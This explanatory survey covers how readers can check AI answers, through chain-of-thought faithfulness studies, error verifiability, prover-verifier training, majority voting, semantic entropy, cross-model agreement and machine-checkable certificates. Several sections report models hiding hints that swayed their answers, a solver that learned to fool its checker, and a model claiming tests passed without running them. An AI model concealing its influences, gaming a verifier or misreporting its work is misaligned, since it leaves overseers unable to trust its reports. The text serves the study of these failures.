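The example also shows how reasoning can be faithful without making errors verifiable, or the reverse. Suppose the user had guessed 114, and the model adopted the guess and then wrote steps leading to it. The steps would be unfaithful, but a reader with a calculator could still find the bad one. Suppose instead that a model gives the date of a treaty and adds only that it remembers the date. That may be a faithful account, but it doesn't help the reader judge whether the date is right. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that reasoning may reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect.

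### Working text, summaries and later explanations

Reasoning models write a long text, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and can draw on it as they go. Editing this text can change the output. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included an expected element in over 99% of their responses. After the experimenters inserted hints into the chain of thought, that share fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

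Users often see a summary of an AI's reasoning, and the summary can leave out the line that contains the mistake. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the "thinking" it returns is a summary of Claude's reasoning and never the raw text.

An explanation that a model writes after giving its answer cannot have produced that answer. It may repeat the original reasoning or be a fresh argument for the same conclusion. It can still be worth checking, just as a textbook proof is useful even if its author first found the result some other way.

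Some researchers also blur these distinctions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Do models mention what changed their answers?

The usual test of faithfulness is to add something that may influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post, explains that if similar questions differ only in the cue, and the answer changes with it, the cue is a cause of the answer. Reasoning that never mentions the cue has left out that cause.

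Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this to reasoning models. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working text in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Working text that left out the hint tended to be longer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, which always pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. In 70% of those cases, an AI judge found that the working text showed that the answer depended on the hint. Individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, and model size made little difference.

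| Source of the hint | Working text showed its influence |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% |
| A note on what the grading program expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

Rates like these depend on how researchers count. A second method, which counted key phrases such as "the professor said", gave a rate of 97% for the professor's opinion instead of 54%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge often saw no sign that the opinion had determined the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly double Chen's figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for the judge.

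By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the working texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a keyword count cannot establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

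The models least often disclosed the influence of an expert's opinion or an earlier answer, which are also the most common influences in ordinary conversation. So if a user writes "I think it's B" and the AI argues well for B, that is little evidence that B is correct. It is safer to ask in a new conversation without suggesting an answer.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that make an error and then correct it without saying so, and models that take clearly illogical shortcuts on hard competition math problems.

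### When the answer depends on writing out the steps

A model doesn't need to work anything out to use a hint such as "a professor says A", so it can use the hint without writing about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's written reasoning should be more informative when the model needs it to get the answer.

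METR gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took effort to decode, such as one that gave the answer 4,056 as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR first measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything down. It then counted a model's written reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in using it. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing, METR found only three that plausibly failed this test.

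The result depends on that generous definition. When METR used a stricter one, which required the models to say they were using a clue, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. The researchers also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues. But for a reader checking an answer, seeing the steps is more useful than being told where the answer came from.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while the model was still writing. On questions that mostly require recall, the programs could often predict the answer long before the written reasoning gave any sign of it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer appeared in the internal activity and the written reasoning at more similar times, and in DeepSeek-R1 the two were closely matched.

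Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its working, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. They then counted how often the planted error led to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, gave these results:

| Type of question | Usual accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
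| Grade-school arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The alterations differed between types of question, but that doesn't explain the trend. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error carried through to the answer in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), individual steps mattered to Kimi-K2.5's answers in only 1% of mathematics problems, but in well over a third of cases when it sorted news stories by topic.

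A wrong step is stronger evidence against the answer when the problem is hard for the model, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied very small models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems and found that 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid steps. Models trained on steps taken from unrelated problems still got 82% of familiar problems right, without ever writing a valid derivation.

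Readers can also notice possible signs of uncertainty in the reasoning without checking it. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal prediction shifted a lot. A passage like "wait, that can't be right" probably reflects real uncertainty, so it is a sensible place to start checking. The study didn't measure whether answers with such passages are wrong more often.

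This evidence may weaken as models improve. Within the DeepSeek family, Boppana and colleagues could predict the final answer earlier in the reasoning of larger models, presumably because those models already knew more of the answers. Later models may be able to recall answers that earlier ones had to work out. Some models can also control what their thinking contains, so it is not always an unguarded record. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at doing this.

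### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Even perfectly faithful reasoning would be of limited use to someone who couldn't find the mistakes in it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure error verifiability directly. A rater first sees a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is right. A rater then makes the same judgment with the model's explanation available. Combining the truth of the answer with the first verdict gives four cases:

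| | First verdict was right | First verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Explanation should keep the rater's acceptance | Explanation should overcome mistaken doubt |
| **Answer is wrong** | Explanation should keep the rater's rejection | Explanation should expose an error the rater missed |

The measure, balanced error verifiability, is the share of verdicts that are correct when raters see the explanation, calculated separately for each of the four cases and then averaged. Equal weighting matters because most answers from a good model are right. If 90% are right, a rater who accepts every answer is correct 90% of the time without detecting any errors. On the balanced measure, that rater scores 1 in the two cases where the answer is right and 0 in the two where it is wrong, for an average of 0.5.

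Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with one. Without explanations, 127 of 152 verdicts were correct (83.6%), compared with 123 of 152 with them (80.9%), a difference well within chance. So the explanations didn't measurably help, but the study is too small to show that they did harm.

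The students had passed a mathematics test, and many could probably solve the problems themselves. Explanations helped weaker raters a great deal. Three language models that had to judge without reasoning first were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answer and 85% when they also saw the explanation. When they were allowed to reason, they reached 85% from the answer alone. So an explanation may be most useful to readers who can follow a solution but couldn't have found it themselves.

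For the larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with the students'. They followed a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training. Raters first judged its answers to grade-school mathematics problems without an explanation, then with one. After seeing the explanation, they rejected 71.7% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted when the model had learned only from example answers, and 60.2% after preference training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training removed clues to the errors, much as Wen and colleagues proposed for persuasive arguments.

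Across seven models and five sets of questions, more accurate models also tended to score lower on error verifiability, and the most accurate were often among the worst, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers.

Selection may explain part of this pattern. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where any explanation would be difficult to judge. Sorting answers by the rater's first verdict only partly corrects for this. Selection could also have contributed to the fall from 71.7% to 60.2%, because the model may have got different questions wrong before and after preference training. The seven models were also either small or well behind today's best. But a reader faces the same difficulty whatever its cause, because a better model's mistakes are rarer and harder to find.

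### What makes errors easier to find

The way reasoning is presented affects how well people find errors in it, although people are poor judges of which presentation helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions of about four steps in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. "Located" is the share of flawed solutions in which people identified the faulty step, and a false alarm is an error reported in a sound solution.

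| Format | Favourite of | Located the error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

When solutions were written as plain steps, people correctly located the error in a flawed solution about 12 times as often as they raised a false alarm on a sound one. The ratio was only 3 for the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution. The exact ranking is uncertain because each figure is based on an average of about 25 judgments, and for factual questions the experimenters planted errors in only two of the formats. Still, asking for plain numbered steps with one calculation or claim in each is easy.

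In practice, the reasoning an AI shows can run to thousands of words. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people complained that long reasoning was repetitive and that they lost track when it returned to earlier points. They often resorted to a web search or their own knowledge.

Checking whether the answer follows from the steps is quicker than checking every step. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), researchers read 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them, or 62%, the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some contained talk about counting but no count, and in others the final number had appeared before the counting began and was then endorsed. Correct answers can have the same defect. Among 80 correct answers to problems beyond a model's usual limit, 30 contained no actual count. If the answer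 can't be derived from the reasoning, the reasoning doesn't support it, but the answer may still be right.

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote explanations without changing the answers. Simpler language, clearer structure and a more professional tone all made errors harder to detect in grade-school mathematics, and had small or mixed effects elsewhere. Rewording the explanations to express the model's own uncertainty usually changed the score by less than 0.02.

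Adding information from outside the explanation worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several alternative solutions and rewrote it to flag any disagreement. This raised error verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested. On factual questions, comparing answers didn't reliably show which claims were false. For those questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model check each claim separately and mark the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

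A reader can often check a calculation using only the steps shown. An explanation of why a medicine is unsafe consists mostly of factual claims, which the reader has to look up because even careful rereading won't reveal which are false.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train models to produce output that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a large model to solve grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and a much smaller one to check the solutions. They trained the models in rounds.

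1. The checker learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of both.
2. The solver then writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for a correct solution that convinces the checker. In the misleading role, it earns reward for a wrong solution that does so.
3. The new solutions, including the misleading ones, go into the checker's training material for the next round.

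For a solution that the checker scores above average, the reward is the score itself, with a plus or minus sign:

| Solver's role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Plus the score | Minus the score |
| Misleading | Minus the score | Plus the score |

Any other solution earns −1. In the helpful role, the solver is therefore rewarded for a convincing solution only if it is correct, and penalized if it is wrong. The misleading role gives the checker practice on subtle errors, so the solver can't rely on the same superficial tricks for long.

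Over the rounds, the checker became harder to fool. People who had 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful solver's work, although only the small checker had taken part in the training. By the end, the helpful solver's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. Training was unstable when the checker had a ten-thousandth of the solver's computing power, and when the checker was as large as the solver, people found the solutions hard to judge.

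Training the solver to be checkable made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the checkable solver and 80% for one trained only to be correct. The method also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one, fairly easy kind of problem.

### Rewarding the answer or the appearance of the reasoning

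Kirchner and colleagues also trained solvers in two simpler ways, one of which rewarded only correct answers. That solver became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, combined several approaches to each question and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the solver often got wrong. This reward gives a solver no incentive to make its reasoning look good or to keep it readable. It also does little for faithfulness, since Chen and colleagues found that training on answers alone made models mention hints only modestly more often before the gains levelled off.

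The other solver earned reward only for convincing the checker. In each round, it learned to exploit the checker's mistakes, and Kirchner and colleagues kept training it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. After they retrained the checker on those solutions, the solver generally took longer to exploit it. But in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may be flawed, people became no better at judging the solver's work.

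Rewarding an AI for convincing reasoning makes that reasoning less useful for judging whether its answer is right, unless the reward also depends on the answer being right. A proof checker is an even stronger safeguard.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The first, the solver, is trained only to be correct. The second, the translator, rewrites each solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. It learns to do this through an adversarial game like Kirchner's. On their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their own version of Kirchner's method reached only 22.3%. They used small models and did not test whether people could judge the translations more easily.

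The translator writes its explanation afterwards, so readers shouldn't take it as a record of how the solver reached its answer. The explanation also keeps the solver's mistakes, and 43% of the answers in this test were wrong. But its steps can give readers a better chance of finding those mistakes.

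## Comparing repeated and independent answers

A reader who can't find a mistake in the steps can ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Agreement between answers is a signal, but unlike a citation or a stated confidence, it can't appear in a single answer. A model can write "I have checked this three times" as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, so the reader has to compare several answers. Their agreement misleads only when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

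Each repetition needs a new conversation, because a model that sees its earlier answer may simply adopt it.

### Majority vote

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Majority voting uses this variation in three steps.

1. Ask the same question several times, in separate conversations.
2. Reduce each response to its final answer, such as a number or a name.
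3. Take the most common answer, and note what share of the responses gave it.

The vote often improves accuracy, but even a large majority can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts correctness, using 265,000 responses that 53 people collected for a graduate computing course by asking each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The error rate across all the science questions was 52%, so high agreement barely helped to identify correct answers. It helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when that model reasoned before answering. Counting only high-agreement answers lowered its error rate from 42% to 28%.

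The science questions had four options each, and some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them. Agreement predicted correctness better on competition mathematics, where answers could be any whole number from 0 to 999. These models are old, and GPT-4.1 answered without reasoning first, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But asking an open question or reordering the options is a better test than repeating a multiple-choice question word for word.

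Generating fifty responses takes fifty times as much computation as generating one, but few questions need that many. In Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the average to 20 responses without changing the error rate.

### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers doesn't work for sentences, because "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" use different words for the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by grouping answers by meaning. Their method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

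Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Examples | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra", "It's Canberra" | 6 | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney", "The capital is Sydney" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 1 | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share. Here it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. For ten answers, it can range from 0 if they all mean the same thing, however different their wording, to 2.30 if they all mean different things. This version uses only counts, so anyone can calculate it from a chatbot's answers. The original also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform similarly.

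One method for checking a long answer splits the text into separate claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. Comparing whole biographies instead could make them look inconsistent merely because one covers a person's family and the other covers their career.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for finding wrong answers. A measure that counted every change of wording as a different answer reached 0.69. Later tests have been less favourable. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.82 for its own method on its own benchmark, although researchers proposing a rival method have some reason to choose a benchmark on which it does well.

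Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the full date a television service launched and others only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### An audit of consistency and sources

*Beyond "Made with AI"* compares inconsistency with another signal, the number of web sources that match an answer. The user study described earlier showed readers a source count that was always right. The technical audit tested whether a program could produce a useful count for 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini, 150 to questions that invite common misconceptions and 50 about recent events.

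The program split each answer into claims and searched the web for each one. It scored each result by the site's reputation and by how many of the claim's capitalised words appeared in the search extract. It also sampled five answers to each question and counted how many of the ten possible pairs were contradictory. If three answers name one winner of an election and two name another, six of the ten pairs are contradictory.

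| AUROC for finding wrong answers | All 200 answers (41 wrong) | Recent events only (3 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Density of matching sources | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Inconsistency between samples | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Both combined | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Overall, source density predicted correctness no better than chance. Many pages mention popular misconceptions, and matching words is a much weaker test than checking that a source supports a claim. Inconsistency between answers was a somewhat better predictor.

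The 0.92 score for recent events rests on only three errors. A fourth error, repeated in all five samples, would have lowered it to about 0.81 or lower. Even the three errors are uncertain, because GPT-4o judged the answers to these questions from memory, without reference answers. The check took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is slow for a conversation but acceptable for an important claim.

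### Errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal only the errors that vary between answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as when a model asked about a cancer drug names the right protein variant on one attempt and a different one on the next. They say it does not catch errors that a model has learned from its training text, since the model repeats those every time.

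Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy distinguished other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54. It can fall below 0.5 because these errors are by definition perfectly consistent, while some correct answers are not.

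Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers than smaller models did, but about as many that stayed the same. If that pattern continues, asking the same model again will reveal a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

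The comparison is simple. The reader puts the same question to a model from another developer, without showing it the first answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared this with semantic entropy on small open models:

| AUROC for finding wrong answers | Ten answers from the same model, grouped by meaning | One answer from a second model |
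|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Trivia, with a text to consult | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Trivia, from memory | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.73 | 0.90 |

One extra answer from a second model did at least as well as ten from the first. However, the second model was always over five percentage points more accurate than the first in these averages. A reader who already uses the best available model can't get that advantage, and one with access to a better model should probably just use its answer.

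Someone who runs the models themselves can use a check that takes even less computation, in which the second model only reads the first one's answer. The check measures how improbable each word is according to the second model's probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.75 on the exam questions, almost as high as with a full second answer, but 0.62 on the mathematics.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives better evidence that the difference between models matters in itself. Liu used one model to generate 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. A majority vote among the 12 chose a correct answer on 37% of the problems. Choosing the solution that matched the consensus of a panel of models from different developers gave a correct answer on 57%, the maximum possible because none of the 12 solutions to the other problems was correct. Four models answering once each also beat 32 answers from a single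 model, and Liu reports that the advantage remained when the models were equally accurate.

The models have to answer separately. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some small models confidently agree on false claims when they exchange views. The same caution applies to models that search the web, because two answers based on the same page are one piece of evidence.

### What agreement between two models implies

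Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. If wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, the models give the same wrong answer on a tenth of that 4%, or 0.4% of all questions. They therefore agree on 64.4% of questions, and when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time (64/64.4).

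Now suppose that the second model repeats half of the first one's errors. Out of 100 questions, the first model gets 20 wrong. The second gives the same wrong answer to 10 of those and answers the other 10 correctly, but it also gets 10 wrong that the first got right. Both models are therefore right on 70 questions and share an error on 10, so an answer they agree on is correct in 70 of 80 cases, or 87.5%.

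| Relation between the errors | Models agree | Chance correct if they agree | Chance the first is correct if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, over ten wrong answers | 64% | 99% | 45% |
| One in ten repeated | 64% | 97% | 50% |
| Half repeated | 80% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Nine in ten repeated | 96% | 81% | 50% |

The more errors the models share, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the answer is correct. The likelihood ratio for agreement falls from 40 in the first row to 1.1 in the last. Disagreement, however, lowers the chance that the first model is right from 80% to about 50% in every row, so a reader who doesn't know how many errors the models share can still treat it as a serious warning.

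### How often models make the same mistake

Models share many more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, which mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

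Adding more models does little about this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The effective number of independent votes among *k* models is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2 independent votes.

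Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy. Unanimity was still useful evidence, because the majority was right on only 72% of all items. Voters were about four times as likely to be unanimous when the majority was right as when it was wrong. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

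A vote can also be less accurate than one good model. On the Colombian law questions, 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best one scored 90.5% alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that voting among three models was usually less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted it. Voting could help slightly when the models were of similar quality.

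How often models give the same wrong answer depends on the kind of question. Liu's panel of four models never all gave the same wrong answer on the 60 competition mathematics problems, but they did on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions from a broad test with ten options. In Liu's simplest model, the chance that all *M* models give the same wrong answer is the chance that they are all wrong, multiplied by *s*^*M*, where *s* is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most likely wrong answer. If all four models are wrong on the same 10% of questions, they give the same wrong answer on 0.6% of all questions when *s* is 0.5 and on 6.6% when it is 0.9.

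Removing the answer options makes accidental agreement less likely, but also takes away lucky guesses. Chen put 79 science questions to a large pool of models. For each question, at least one model chose the right answer when given options. Without options, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. Even a very large pool can therefore lack the right answer, though Chen's count doesn't show whether the models' wrong answers matched.

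Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, is sensible but gives only weak protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge claims as true or false. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also trained small programs to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of program, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in the different-family pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type, different-family pairs did slightly worse.

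The same study describes a check that needs no answer key. The reader asks whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, in a separate conversation, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But a model that consistently gets such comparisons backwards passes the check.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more alike

Training can make agreement between repeated answers a weaker sign of correctness, even if nobody rewards agreement itself. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. If it always gives the first, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours always giving the likelier one, and a reader who sees the same answer each time can't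 tell that it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that learning to predict text tends to make the share of samples with a given meaning match the chance that this meaning is correct, and that later reinforcement learning can break the match. Ding's results fit this prediction. On 48 science questions, Claude Opus 4.7 repeated its answers across samples more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly less accurate, at 58% against 63%. This comparison can't show that training caused the difference, and the accuracy gap amounts to only two or three answers.

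In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2, an older model, was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the version without preference training. Rewording a question may therefore reveal uncertainty that repeating the same wording misses.

More encouragingly, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites work in which agreement in meaning remained well calibrated on short answers, even though the probabilities of individual words did not. Developers could also train models to make agreement a better sign of correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes combining a reward for correct answers with one that shapes how much a model's samples agree, so that only correct answers recur.

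Training could also make different models more alike, for instance if developers train them on each other's text. None of these studies isolates that effect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors, and that more accurate models do so even when their developers and designs differ. Common training text could explain this, but so could the questions, because those that good models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Models do not yet seem to make the same mistakes in every field, since Tan and colleagues found only a small overlap and there were almost no shared errors in Liu's mathematics problems.

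## Using artifacts that a machine can check

Agreement between answers makes them more likely to be right, but models that share a mistake will agree on it. For some questions, a reader can get better evidence by asking for an artifact, such as code, a proof or a calculation, that anyone can check without trusting its author.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,051. If they divide by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), they won't find a factor until the 23rd prime, 83. If an AI system tells them that 8,051 = 83 × 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication. This check is equally reliable whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess.

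Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. It makes a claim quick to confirm, however hard the certificate was to find. If the model had wrongly answered 83 × 93, multiplying the two numbers would give 7,719 and reveal the error, however confident the surrounding prose. Because a wrong answer can't have a valid certificate, the likelihood ratio of a valid certificate has no upper limit, apart from the chance of a mistake in the multiplication.

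The gap in difficulty between finding a number's factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. RSA encryption depends on that gap, because anyone who can split a large public number into its two prime factors can read the messages it protects. Cryptographers have published a series of such numbers as challenges. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor one with 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors, each 135 digits long, and a laptop can multiply them in well under a second. The last three digits can be checked by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

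*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding the factors of RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 30 years. Claude adapted existing software to run on up to 2,048 processors. The underlying method became no faster, according to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026).

Multiplying the factors doesn't confirm any of this history. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how another researcher had set the previous record earlier that month. In *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Hall (2026) asks whether that researcher really used only "good old pencil and paper". Whatever the answer, anyone can check whether his factors are right. Weis also concluded that many organisations with large fleets of processors could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys,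 but that is a judgment about costs and has no certificate to check.

For many yes-or-no questions, only one of the two answers is sure to have a short certificate. A model can prove that a delivery van can visit 40 towns in under 900 kilometres by giving the route, but there may be no short proof that no such route exists.

### What a successful check establishes

The table ranks artifacts by how little a reader still has to take on trust after a successful check.

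| Artifact | What a successful check establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The claim itself | How the author found it, and what follows from it |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what the reader thinks |
| Rerun calculation | These inputs and this formula give this result | Whether the inputs and formula are right |
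| Code that passes tests | The code gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Every other input |
| Report that a test was run | Nothing, until somebody reruns the test | Whether the test took place, and its result |

The ranking doesn't measure value, since a certificate usually settles a narrow claim and a formal proof can settle a very broad one.

Rerunning a calculation catches mistakes in arithmetic but not in the set-up. Suppose a saver asks an AI what €10,000 will grow to in ten years at 4% a year, and it answers €14,802. A spreadsheet will give the same figure. But if the account also charges 1% a year, the correct figure is about €13,400, and rerunning the original formula won't show that the fee was left out. Similarly, a program can check that a cited page opens, but a person has to judge whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

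The last row is weak evidence because a model can write "all 48 tests pass" just as easily when it ran none of them. A log from a system that the model can't edit is better evidence, and rerunning the tests is better still.

### How Lean checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people leave it to a computer. Mathematicians' favourite program for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

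1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with more than 100,000 of them and nearly 300,000 theorems.
2. The author writes a proof, using whatever help they like. Lean expands it into a fully explicit argument.
3. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

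Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore like checking that a program never uses text where it needs a number. Readers can miss a gap in a persuasive informal argument, but Lean's kernel checks every step.

Formal proofs now take much less time to produce. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that their proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long.

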